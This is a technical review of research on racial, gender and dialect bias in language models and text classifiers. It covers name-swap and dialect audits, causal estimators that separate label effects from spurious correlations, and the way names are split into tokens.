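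Most differences were a few percentage points or less, and 116 of the 2,964 tests (4%) were significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. On average, models were 6.0 points less likely to call a person with a Black name self-disciplined. They were 4.3 points more likely to call a person with an Asian name intelligent, but 3.6 points less likely to call that person confident. All 19 models rated people with Arab names and people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 7.6 and 3.1 points respectively. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, by contrast, applicants with White names received more callbacks than applicants with Black names.

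Törnberg relies heavily on this agreement between models. For instance, 18 of the 19 rated people with Black names as more aggressive, although the average difference was only 1.2 points and just one model's result was significant. If the models were independent and equally likely to lean either way, at least 18 would lean the same way less than once in 10,000 tries. But they are not independent, because they all judged the same names and learned from similar text, so an oddity in the list of names could push them all in one direction. The Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which may suggest an older person. Törnberg's t-tests don't account for the shared names either.

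In the second experiment, Törnberg rewrote 15 introductions and 20 confrontational messages from Standard American English into African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The rewrites used features such as "ain't" and "gon'". This time 121 of 304 tests (40%) were significant. The table shows the average change in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points, for some of the questions used in both experiments.

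| Question | Black name instead of White name | African American instead of Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Poor | +0.5 | +7.8 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |

A hiring audit would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it signalled race through names or dialect. Törnberg argues that developers trained their models to avoid discrimination by name, which is the easiest kind to check, and overcorrected, while largely leaving dialect alone. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

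The two columns also measure different things, since a name swap changes one word while the dialect version changes the wording and grammar of the whole text. A model that answers "no" to a question about professional tone may be judging how formal the text is, which the rewriting does affect. Formality explains the answers to other questions less well. Llama 4 Maverick associated the speaker with prison in 22% of its answers about the African American English introductions and in none of its answers about the standard ones.

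In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three large language models 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. They signalled the user's race through a name, dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. Names produced little or no average difference between the advice given to Black and White users, while dialect and explicit labels often produced one. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals produced differences in clearly opposite directions.

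### Names and decisions

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, studied decisions rather than impressions. They wrote 3,000 short cases in ten fields, including hiring, lending, medicine and criminal sentencing, and had eleven language models choose from a fixed set of options for each. In one case, the model must recommend a diversion program, probation or prison for a first-time offender, who is named James Smith in one version and Jamal Washington in the other. Other cases change the prestige of a source, such as Harvard or a community college, or frame the same statistic positively or negatively.

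Changing a name or another demographic detail altered the decision in 2.2% of pairs on average, compared with 5.8% for changing the source and 5.0% for changing the presentation. The rate for demographic changes ranged from zero for GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.0% for Qwen3-32B. Each model judged only about 100 demographic pairs, so one flipped decision moves its rate by about one percentage point.

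Basu and Chakraborty also made 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, such as "substantial" for "significant". These edits should not matter, but they changed about 5% of decisions. The demographic swaps changed a smaller share overall, and less than 5% in each of the ten fields.

Decisions changed more often in cases based on real criminal records from Florida's COMPAS data, published by the news organisation ProPublica. GPT-5.2 changed its decision in 7.5% of 200 demographic pairs from these cases, compared with 2.0% of pairs from the invented cases. The 95% interval for the real cases, 4.6% to 12.0%, includes the 5% baseline. That baseline came from the invented cases, and decisions on real cases may be less stable under any edit.

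In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in the applicant's name and asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, treated the two applicants differently in 1,396 pairs (5.8%). It invited only the White applicant in 953 of these and only the Black applicant in 443, a net advantage for White names of 2.1 percentage points.

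Of the thirteen newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. The gender gap also reversed, from favouring men in GPT-3.5-turbo to favouring women in most later models. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how companies train models after the initial training on text. This fits Törnberg's hireability results, but the evidence for the earlier half of the trend comes from a single model.

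Two recent audits found even less. In Vohra and Ravikiran's name-only test, none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their race. Candidates listed first gained 0.09 standard deviations in the rankings, while the largest demographic effect was 0.05. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) had 17 models assess patients in pain, with race and sex either stated or signalled by a name. In its larger study, none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction across all models. The few that were significant within a single model favoured Black patients.

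Young and Matthews could rule out a difference of more than one point on a ten-point scale of pain severity, but their smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions to prescribe opioids.

### Agreement, reversals and missing baselines

Most of these studies found that names have a small average effect, usually a few hundredths of the scale or a few percentage points. The direction of the effect varies much more. In 2018, most sentiment systems associated Black names with unpleasant emotions. In hiring, the one model from 2023 favoured White names, while several later models favour Black names. Törnberg found models that rated people with Black names as more hireable but less self-disciplined. A general claim that language models favour or disfavour a group therefore needs to specify the task, the model and how the text signals the group.

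Most of these studies also lack a comparison with harmless edits, which is needed to interpret an absolute gap, score range or flip rate. Kiritchenko and Mohammad, Prabhakaran and colleagues, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, Törnberg, and Gao and colleagues did not run one. Differences in the same direction across many pairs are still evidence of more than random variation.

Young and Matthews measured how often a model changes its answer when it gets exactly the same prompt again. This captures randomness in the output, but not the model's sensitivity to wording. Among the studies in this section, only Basu and Chakraborty's reports a flip rate for harmless rewording, which was more than twice the rate for demographic swaps. Yang and colleagues found that paraphrasing a patient's description in medical questions changed the diagnosis about as often as changing the patient's gender.

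## When does a non-zero effect show a spurious correlation?

Film reviewers often include a rating such as "8/10" in their reviews. These ratings are a good guide to whether a review is positive, but researchers have often treated them as a spurious feature that a sentiment classifier should ignore. In *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, Bansal and Sharma (2023) use two IMDB reviews to argue against this. One includes a good rating but is negative overall, so a classifier that relies on the rating gets it wrong. The other is ambiguous apart from its "8/10", which is the best clue to the reviewer's opinion.

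A good sentiment classifier's score should therefore usually fall when someone deletes "8/10". A non-zero substitution effect is a problem only if it differs from the label effect, the change in the correct label. Let T be 1 if the term is present and 0 if it is absent, let X be the rest of the text, and let Y be the correct label, 1 or 0. The mismatch is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f(X,1) - f(X,0)]}_{\text{substitution effect}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(X,1) - Y(X,0)]}_{\text{label effect}}$$

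A researcher can measure the substitution effect exactly by running the classifier, but has to estimate the label effect or argue for a value, because nobody has labeled the edited texts. Suppose a high rating raises the share of positive labels by 50 percentage points and the classifier's average score by 70, so the mismatch is 20 points. A classifier that ignored ratings would have a mismatch of −50 points, even though a swap test would show no effect.

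*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* uses a word's probability of necessity to assess whether the word should matter. This is the chance that the correct label would change if another word that fits the context replaced it. It is close to zero for the title "Titanic" in a film review and often high for "not", so checking that predictions stay the same is a fair test only for "Titanic". Even "Titanic" matters in a sentence that compares another film to it. Identity terms in toxicity detection mostly have a low probability of necessity too, with exceptions such as "gay" in "That's so gay".

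A mismatch can have causes other than a misleading correlation in the training data. For example, a classifier may give too much weight to "not" because it never learned how double negatives work.

### Why a term and its context go together

Bansal and Sharma use a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, to describe how a labeled text is produced. The writer's intent has arrows to the term, T, and to the rest of the text, X. T and X each have an arrow to the label, Y, because annotators read the whole text before they label it.

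This gives two routes between T and Y. One is the direct arrow, which is the label effect. The other runs from T back to the writer's intent, then forward through X to Y. Someone who loved a film is likely to write "9/10" and to fill the review with praise, so high ratings and positive labels would be correlated even if the ratings never influenced an annotator. A classifier can fit such data fairly well by giving the rating too much weight and the praise too little.

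Comparing texts with the same X blocks the indirect route. *CausalSent* (Frees and Pollack, 2025) questions the graph's assumption that T and X are related only through the writer's intent, because people also choose each word based on the words before it. A swap test still isolates the direct arrow in the paper's version of the graph, since it holds X fixed.

The arrow from text to label is also debatable. Eisenstein points out that a writer may have the label in mind first and write the text to fit. In the "8/10" example, the IMDB labels come from the stars that reviewers gave, so deleting "8/10" from a review would not change its stars. The label effect makes sense here only as the change in what a reader would conclude.

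### Comparing matched sentences

The simplest way to estimate a label effect is to find real sentences that are nearly the same apart from the word in question. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, did this for words that a simple classifier had associated strongly with one label. They removed the word from each sentence that contained it, represented up to five words on either side as a list of numbers from BERT, and searched for the most similar context around a different word. With labels of +1 and −1, the estimated effect of word w is

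$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s \,\ni\, w} (y_s - y_{s^*})$$

where s* is the best match for sentence s, and N is the number of sentences containing w. For example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence, and its match, with "rare" instead of "refreshing", comes from a negative one. This pair contributes +2. A positive sentence with "under the direction of spielberg" matches another positive sentence with "under the direction of kevin", which contributes 0.

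Many words have no close match, and then the estimate partly reflects other differences between the sentences. Wang and Culotta noticed that words with similar estimated effects could differ greatly in the quality of their matches, and that good matches were a sign that a word was genuine. So they trained a second classifier to sort words into spurious and genuine, using the estimated effect, the similarity of the matches and other features. People had labeled between 113 and 264 words in each dataset to train and test this classifier.

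This classifier correctly ranked a random pair of one spurious and one genuine word 66% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on toxic Wikipedia comments. This is accurate enough for drawing up a list of suspicious words, but not for deciding whether any one word is spurious. The method also requires people to decide beforehand which training words are spurious.

### Correcting a biased model

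Another approach is to train a model g to predict the label and then use its predictions for the texts that nobody labeled. The direct estimate is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g(X_i,1) - g(X_i,0)\big)$$

The direct estimate is just the substitution effect of g. If g gives a term too much weight because T and X are correlated, the direct estimate is too high by the same amount. Using it to check g for spurious correlations would be circular, since the difference between the estimate and g's substitution effect would always be zero.

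A doubly robust estimate corrects g by looking at its errors on real labels. It needs the propensity P(X), which is the probability that the term appears given the rest of the text. Each text gets a weight

$$\alpha(Z_i) = \frac{T_i}{P(X_i)} - \frac{1-T_i}{1-P(X_i)}$$

where Z is the complete text, and the estimate becomes

$$\hat\tau_{\text{DR}} = \hat\tau_{\text{direct}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha(Z_i)\,\big(Y_i - g(Z_i)\big)$$

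In an invented set of 200 comments, 100 are about violence and 100 are about peaceful subjects. The word "kill" appears in 90 of the violent comments and 10 of the peaceful ones. It raises the share labeled toxic by 10 percentage points in both groups, so the true label effect is 0.10. A classifier that checks only for "kill" gives a score of 0.84 when the word is present and 0.26 when it is absent, which are the correct averages for those two sets of comments. Its direct estimate is therefore 0.58.

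| Subject | "Kill" | Comments | Share labeled toxic | Score | Weight | Comments × weight × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | present | 90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.11 | +6 |
| Violent | absent | 10 | 0.80 | 0.26 | −10 | −54 |
| Peaceful | present | 10 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 10 | −54 |
| Peaceful | absent | 90 | 0.20 | 0.26 | −1.11 | +6 |

The last column sums to −96. Dividing by 200 gives a correction of −0.48, which lowers the estimate to 0.10. Most of the correction comes from the 20 comments that break the usual pattern. The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either g or the propensities are correct. In this example g was badly wrong, but the propensities were exact.

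The estimate requires overlap, meaning every kind of context must sometimes occur with the term and sometimes without it. Overlap in the example is 10%. At 1%, the rare comments would have weights of 100 or −100, and changing the label of one of them would move the estimate by 0.5. Low overlap is normal in text because most words are very unlikely in most contexts.

### The Riesz estimator

Bansal and Sharma avoid dividing by small probabilities by having a neural network learn the weights directly. They rely on the Riesz representation theorem, which guarantees under certain conditions that there is a weighting function α, called the Riesz representer, such that

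$$\mathbb{E}[h(X,1) - h(X,0)] = \mathbb{E}[\alpha(Z)\,h(Z)]$$

for any function h whose square has a finite average. *Two Approaches to Direct Estimation of Riesz Representers* (2026) describes these weights as a generalisation of the ones based on propensities.

The network's output, a(Z), should be as close as possible to α(Z), which is unknown. The average squared distance between them is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\alpha - a)^2] = \mathbb{E}[\alpha^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha a] + \mathbb{E}[a^2]$$

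The network cannot change E[α²], so training can ignore it. By the theorem, with a in place of h, E[αa] equals E[a(X,1) − a(X,0)]. Training therefore only has to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a(Z)^2 - 2\,(a(X,1) - a(X,0))\big]$$

which contains nothing unknown. The learned weights then replace the propensity-based ones in the doubly robust formula. Bansal and Sharma used one BERT model with two outputs, one for the label and one for the weight.

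They tested the method on toxicity data where they knew the true label effect because they had created it. They put the word "Treated" or "Untreated" in front of comments from news websites, choosing the word based on the rest of the comment, and then changed some labels so that "Treated" had an effect of 10, 30 or 50 percentage points. The table gives the errors in percentage points when the estimators used BERT.

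| True effect | Estimator | 1% overlap | 5% overlap | 10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Direct | 8.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 | Propensity | 8.5 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| 10 | Riesz | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 30 | Direct | 22.1 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| 30 | Propensity | 29.0 | 23.6 | 9.6 |
| 30 | Riesz | 0.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 50 | Direct | 20.4 | 17.4 | 11.6 |
| 50 | Propensity | 47.3 | 31.4 | 13.2 |
| 50 | Riesz | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

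The propensity-based estimate was worse than the uncorrected direct estimate in every row of this comparison, and the Riesz estimate was the best in all but one. However, the Riesz errors at 1% overlap are less impressive than they look. Bansal and Sharma describe the figures as mean absolute errors over three runs, but they report a spread of 5.3 for the 0.6, and three absolute errors that average 0.6 can't vary that much. The 0.6 is probably the error of the average estimate, so a single run could easily be several points off. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the Riesz errors at 1% overlap were 5.9, 16.5 and 15.6 points, which for the two larger effects was only slightly better than the direct estimate.

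On real IMDB reviews, where nobody knows the true effect, the direct estimate of a high rating's effect was 72 points and the Riesz estimate was 53. If the Riesz estimate is right, a classifier should respond strongly to "8/10", but about 19 points less than it does after ordinary training.

### Later tests

Frees and Pollack tested a similar estimator on IMDB reviews with DistilBERT. They added an irrelevant word such as "artichoke" to some of the reviews and changed labels to give the word a known effect. In the best set-up, the average error was between 10% and 22% of the true effect. They describe this as better than the errors of 31% to 59% in the earlier work, but those are Bansal and Sharma's DistilBERT results at 1% overlap, on different data. The BERT errors in the table above would be 2% to 27% by the same measure.

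The results depended heavily on the design of the network. When the true effect was 0.50, a linear output layer for sentiment gave an average estimate of 0.47, while a more complex one gave 0.03. When Frees and Pollack let the underlying language model change during training, some estimates exceeded 1, which is impossible for a change in probability. The set-up they tuned on film reviews overestimated effects in toxicity data by a factor of about 1.5 to 3.

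They also estimated the effect of "love" in real reviews. Reviews containing the word are 18.4 percentage points more likely to be positive, but the estimated effect was only 2.9 points. A small effect is plausible because reviewers often use "love" to describe the plot, as in "falls in love". But the tests with known effects show that an estimate this small could have a large relative error.

Frees and Pollack also hoped to use Llama 3, a much larger language model, but training it was too slow on their hardware. There is therefore little evidence on whether newer models make Riesz estimates of label effects more reliable.

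Other recent work focuses on how to represent the rest of the text. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) predicts both the outcome and the presence of the feature from other features of the text, then estimates the effect from what these predictions leave unexplained. Each text's predictions come from models trained on other texts, a precaution against overfitting that Frees and Pollack recommend but did not take. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) shows that a poor representation of the other words biases the estimate, and measures how sensitive the result is to this problem and to low overlap. Reducing one problem can worsen the other, because a fuller description of the context removes more confounding but also makes it easier to predict whether the term is present, which reduces overlap.

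### The label effect of an identity term

Bansal and Sharma applied the Riesz estimator to single words in the toxicity data. The estimated effect was 0.1 points for "guys", 14.6 for "racist", 22.3 for "gay", 12.9 for "black" and 9.9 for "white". They thought "gay" and "black" should have no effect on toxicity, so they took these figures as a possible sign of annotator bias.

All the methods above estimate a term's effect on the labels in the dataset, and those labels may be wrong. If annotators were too quick to call comments about gay people toxic, a classifier could match the estimated label effect and still be biased. The 22.3 points could also come partly from confounding that the estimator failed to remove, or from comments that really do use "gay" as an insult.

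These figures also compare a word's presence with its absence, whereas a swap test compares one term with another. Subtracting the estimate for "white" from the one for "black" suggests that replacing "white" with "black" raises the share of toxic labels by about 3 points. This estimate is rough because the two words appear in different comments.

Annotators also disagree about what is toxic. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings from members of the group that a text targets with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than group members did, and content about Asian people as less toxic. An identity term's effect on the label may therefore depend on who does the labeling.

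A researcher can avoid estimating the label effect by using only edits that should leave the correct label unchanged. If the label effect is zero, any consistent change in the prediction is a mismatch. Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model remove a suspicious pattern from a text and another check that the edit preserved the meaning relevant to the label. In an audit of 100 edits that passed this check, 94 left the correct label unchanged.

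Ravuru and Srivastava found ten suspicious patterns in the toxicity data, six of which contained identity terms, and the predictions of both BERT and RoBERTa depended on all ten. In two sentiment datasets, the predictions depended on none of the 13 patterns tested. When a comment contained several patterns, the edit usually removed them together, so they treat each measured effect as an upper bound on what one pattern contributes. When they removed one pattern at a time, they found that for BERT, one of the ten no longer met their criteria.

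### Does a small Causal ATE prove that a word is spurious?

Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023), in *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, propose a score that they say stays low for spurious words. They replace a word w with other words that a language model considers likely in the same place, and average the change in a classifier's score f:

$$\text{ATE}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{s \,\ni\, w}\Big[f(s) - \mathbb{E}_{w'}[f(s')]\Big]$$

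The sentence s contains the word w, and s' is the same sentence with w replaced by w'. The average treatment effect (ATE) here is a substitution effect averaged over many replacement words, so it doesn't measure the label effect.

Madhavan and Wadhawan prove that the score of a spurious word is at most 0.25. The proof uses a very simple classifier. Each word's score is the share of sentences containing it that annotators labeled toxic, and a sentence's score is the highest score of any of its words. There are two further assumptions:

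- The replacement word has a lower score than the highest-scoring word in the rest of the sentence.
- Every toxic sentence that contains the spurious word also contains another word with a higher score.

Suppose a share p of the sentences containing w are toxic. In those sentences another word determines the score, so replacing w doesn't change it. In the other 1 − p, the score can fall by at most p, the score of w itself. The average change is therefore at most p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25.

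Real classifiers don't score sentences by their highest-scoring word, and the bound can fail for them. For example, a neural network might give every sentence containing "gay" a score of 1 and score all other sentences correctly. If 40% of the sentences containing "gay" are toxic because of some other word, replacing "gay" leaves their scores at 1 and lowers the others from 1 to 0. The Causal ATE is then 0.6, although "gay" is spurious by the paper's definition.

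A score below 0.25 doesn't show that a word is spurious either, because an insult that usually appears beside worse insults could also score low. A limit of 0.25 is also very lenient for bias, since most name swaps move scores by only a few percentage points.

In tests on two datasets with seven types of classifier, no identity term had a Causal ATE above 0.22. For "gay", one logistic regression model predicted a toxicity of 0.47, while the Causal ATE was 0.17. Madhavan and Wadhawan present such gaps as a reduction in bias. But the prediction is a level of toxicity and the Causal ATE is a change in it, so the Causal ATE would often be smaller even for a toxic word. Their tables include only identity terms, so they don't show whether the Causal ATE distinguishes identity terms from insults.

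### Training a classifier to match the label effect

Estimates of label effects can also help researchers retrain a classifier. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) generated new training examples by replacing words that determine the label with their antonyms and reversing the label. They treated a word as a likely cause of the label if a sentence containing it matched one with the opposite label, with a context similarity above 0.95. People agreed with about 84% of these choices.

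In data from Amazon book reviews, "free" was associated with negative reviews, such as "This was a free book that sounded boring to me." A new version of this review replaces "boring" with "interesting" and has a positive label, so "free" now also appears in a positive example. After retraining, the weight of "free" in the classifier moved from −1.41 to −0.92. Accuracy on reviews that people had edited to reverse their meaning rose from 51% to 62%, while accuracy on the original reviews fell from 89% to 87%.

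This method assumes that swapping in an antonym always reverses the label. Bansal and Sharma's version, Feature Effect Augmentation, instead bases how often the label changes on the term's estimated effect. When adding a term, it keeps all the positive labels and changes a share τ/p₀ of the negative ones to positive, where τ is the estimated effect and p₀ is the share of texts without the term that have a negative label. If p₀ is 0.8 and τ is 0.2, it changes a quarter of the negative labels, so the share of positive labels rises from 20% to 40%. Removing a term works in the opposite direction. Setting τ to zero trains the classifier to ignore the term.

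The table shows Bansal and Sharma's results with BERT. In each cell, the first figure is overall accuracy and the second is the average accuracy across four groups (positive and negative texts, with and without the term). This average gives much more weight to texts that break the usual pattern.

| Data and term | Ordinary training | Estimated label effect | Zero effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, artificial word | 87.8% / 51.0% | 87.6% / 52.4% | 87.0% / 52.0% |
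| Toxicity, "kill" | 79.4% / 65.2% | 79.7% / 66.3% | 78.9% / 65.9% |
| Film reviews, high rating | 89.0% / 56.3% | 89.4% / 63.4% | 89.3% / 68.0% |

Training for the estimated effect gave slightly better overall accuracy than training for zero effect on all three datasets, and again when Bansal and Sharma repeated the tests with DistilBERT. Each approach had the higher group average in three of the six comparisons. The difference was largest for negative film reviews that contained a high rating. The classifier got 6% of these right after ordinary training, 15% after training for the estimated effect and 33% after training for zero effect.

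However, using the group average to choose between the two favours classifiers that ignore ratings, even though the ratings in this dataset agree with the label 90% of the time. The average gives negative reviews with high ratings the same weight as positive reviews with high ratings, so a high rating alone does not help predict the label. Bansal and Sharma also report only the accuracy of the retrained classifiers, not their substitution effects, so it is unclear how closely any of them matched the effect they were trained for.

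## What else changes when a name or race word is swapped?

Replacing "Emily" with "Lakisha" on a job application should not change a classifier's hiring decision. If it consistently does, something is wrong, but the swap alone does not show which property of the name caused the change. A first name suggests a gender, race, age and social class. It is also common or rare, and a language model may process it in one piece or several. Most swaps change more than one of these properties at once.

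Race and class are especially hard to separate in American names. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, cites research by Gaddis which found that people see names common among highly educated mothers as less distinctively Black or White than names common among less educated mothers of the same race. Researchers who pick the most recognisably Black names therefore tend to choose names that also suggest less education, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did for women. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of hiring, lending and medical decisions, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the perceived class of their names closely tracked the intended race, so they treat any disparity as a response to everything the name suggests.

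### One token or several

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of common words and word fragments. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, give the example of "Emily", which can be a single token, while "Emilee" is split into "Emi" and "lee". The two names suggest much the same person, but the model has to combine two tokens to represent "Emilee".

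Nayeem and Rafiei ran 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register through 12 tokenizers. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all 12. Among the more common names, 64.8% of White men's names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1% of Black women's names. Popularity and length explain part of the difference, but after adjusting for both, the odds of a name being a single token were still 58% lower for Black names than for White names, and more than three times as high for men's names as for women's. An audit that compares typical White and Black names is therefore partly comparing single-token names with names split into several tokens.

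### Nichelle and Nancy

In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) tested whether differences in tokenization could explain why models treat demographic groups differently. They used Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. In one question, Kai "made a wish and truly believed that it would come true", and the model must choose how to describe Kai. The best answer is "a believing person", regardless of the name used.

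The main tests, on BERT, used up to 30 names for each combination of race or ethnicity (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian), gender, and token count (one, two or three). With the resulting 686 names, one of these properties could be varied while the other two were held fixed.

They then used SODAPOP, an existing method for finding social biases in such models, to generate many wrong answers and record how often the model chose one containing a given word, for each name. For example, the model chose a wrong answer containing "violent" in 183 of 5,457 questions about Nichelle, or 3.4%. Repeating this for 736 words gave each name a profile of 736 percentages.

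To compare two groups of names, An and Rudinger averaged three randomly chosen profiles from each group, then checked whether each name's profile was closer to its own group's average. If the model's profiles did not differ between the groups, this test would match names to the correct group about half the time. They also repeated the procedure 10,000 times with the names shuffled between groups to see how high the accuracy could get by chance.

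For BERT, accuracy was close to 100% in most comparisons. The profiles of Black and White women's names separated perfectly even when all the names were single tokens, so token count cannot fully explain the difference between races. Token count also mattered when race and gender were fixed, for instance between single-token and three-token Black women's names. Gender usually mattered too, although the model did not distinguish between single-token Asian men's and women's names. The results were weaker for two other models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which split names differently ("Nancy" is one token in BERT and two in the others).

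These accuracies cannot show which property matters most, because so many are near the maximum. They also measure how consistently two groups differ, rather than how much or in whose favour. Two sets of profiles could be perfectly separable even if every percentage differed only slightly.

There is much less evidence on frequency. An and Rudinger counted how often 608 of the names appear in Wikipedia and a collection of books, which were part of the training text for BERT and RoBERTa. Single-token names were more frequent on average, while two-token and three-token names had similar, lower frequencies. In a plot of the profiles, names of similar frequency clustered only weakly. An and Rudinger did not hold frequency fixed, so it could explain some of the difference between single-token and longer names. It could also explain some of the difference by race, since single-token White names may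 be more frequent than single-token Black names. It is less likely to affect the comparison between two-token and three-token names, because their frequencies were similar.

An and Rudinger also tried to remove the differences by retraining BERT on copies of the questions with names spread evenly over all the groups. This made the training set 16 times as large, but the profiles still separated. They concluded that the model had picked up the differences mainly during its original training on general text.

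### Does a single token help?

Nayeem and Rafiei came closer to isolating token count. They made 200 pairs of names, each with one single-token name and one name of two or three tokens. The names in each pair were associated with the same race and gender, and were similar in length and in popularity among Florida voters. Using prompts about a fellowship, a job, a medical assessment and a loan, they measured which adjectives three small language models favoured for each name at an intermediate stage of processing.

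On average, single-token names shifted 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points of probability towards adjectives that fit the task. These were favourable words like "excellent" in the fellowship prompts, but words like "worried" in the medical prompts. Before the models produced an output, the effect shrank for the fellowship and reversed for the job and the medical assessment. These results therefore do not show that people with single-token names get better decisions. They also do not fully rule out frequency as the cause, because a name's popularity among voters may differ from its frequency in the training text, for example if it belongs to a celebrity.

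Names also differ in spelling. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, swapped 60 names into professional profiles and measured how highly a search model scored each profile as a match for a query such as "Who is an experienced doctor?" Kong then tried to predict each name's effect on the part of the score that comes from words like "who" and "is", using only data from the other 59 names. Short letter sequences explained 13% of the variation in this effect, gender 14%, and race and gender together 11%. Letter sequences and group labels combined explained 19%. Names from the same group often share letter patterns, so these results don't show whether the model responds to the spelling or to the group.

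### Gender, age, popularity and race

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to compare the influence of several properties of names directly. They gave small language models a sentence with a blank, such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025", and asked which of two names fitted better. The names came from the 500 most popular American names for each gender in the 1980s and the 2010s. Half of the pairs had the same gender but different decades, and half had the same decade but different genders. This pairing separates gender from age, but for popularity and race the study relied on statistical adjustment.

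The abstract mentions six models, but the results cover five, with 60,000 answers each. The table shows how a one-unit difference in each property multiplied the odds that a model chose a name. A figure above 1 means the model preferred names with that property. The figures are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients because some of the odds in its text do not match those coefficients.

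| Model | Woman's name | 1980s name | More popular name | More strongly White name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.5 | 1.55 | 1.90 | 1.79 | 1.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.63 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| Llama | 1.28 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 | 1.78 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 0.98 |
| Mistral | 2.20 | 1.41 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

Bhetwal and colleagues rank gender as the strongest influence, followed by age, popularity and race. Gender came first in four of the models, but in Phi both age and popularity mattered more than gender. They also write that every model leaned towards older and Whiter names, but their coefficients show that Llama slightly preferred newer names and that both Llama and Gemma slightly preferred less strongly White ones. The low rank of race is uncertain because the paper does not state the units for race or popularity, and a different scale would change the size of those coefficients.

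The age result may have little to do with bias. One sentence reads "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday", and others mention retirement savings and a 20th school reunion. A name from the 1980s is the better guess for these sentences, so the two names should get different answers.

Bhetwal and colleagues left token count out of the regression because a plot showed no clear link between token count and how often the models chose a name. An and Rudinger's results don't necessarily conflict with this. Very popular names vary less in token count, and a property of a name can change which words a model associates with it without making the model choose that name more often overall.

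### Why "White president" is unusual text

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by stating the group outright, as in "a Black president". But American writers usually mention a person's race when the person is not White and leave it out otherwise, so they are much more likely to write "Black president" than "White president". Similarly, "CEO" often refers to a man, while a woman is called a "female CEO". Linguists call this asymmetry markedness. The group that usually goes unstated is unmarked, and the others are marked.

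Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, found a strange result that may come from markedness. They filled templates with words for six groups: African American, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White. The templates came from three sources:

- The Amazon set gives 3,300 sentences, divided equally between positive, neutral and negative. One positive template is "It was a splendid show of [race] heritage."
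- NS-Prompts gives 48,840 job descriptions based on Wikipedia, such as "A [race] cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." All are neutral.
- Regard gives 5,555 short statements about a person, such as "[person] was a pimp", with all three labels.

They trained models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative, using training sentences that did not come from the templates. The models had between 125 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and they trained each one five times.

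The main measure is based on the false positive rate (FPR). For the negative label, this is the share of positive and neutral sentences that a model wrongly calls negative. The gap for a group g is its rate minus the average rate over all G groups:

$$\text{gap}(g) = \text{FPR}(g) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{h=1}^{G}\text{FPR}(h)$$

If a model wrongly calls 20% of these sentences negative when they mention one group, and the average over the six groups is 12%, that group's gap is 8 percentage points. A second gap uses the share of negative and neutral sentences that the model wrongly calls positive. The model treats a group unfavourably when the group's first gap is high and its second is low.

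In the Amazon set, most models misread White sentences as negative significantly more often than average, and every model misread them as positive significantly less often. In NS-Prompts, every model again misread White sentences as positive less often, but only the RoBERTa and Llama 2 models clearly misread them as negative more often. The Regard results were similar to the Amazon ones, but the differences were smaller. For every model and dataset, the White gap for wrongly positive labels was the highest or lowest of the six groups.

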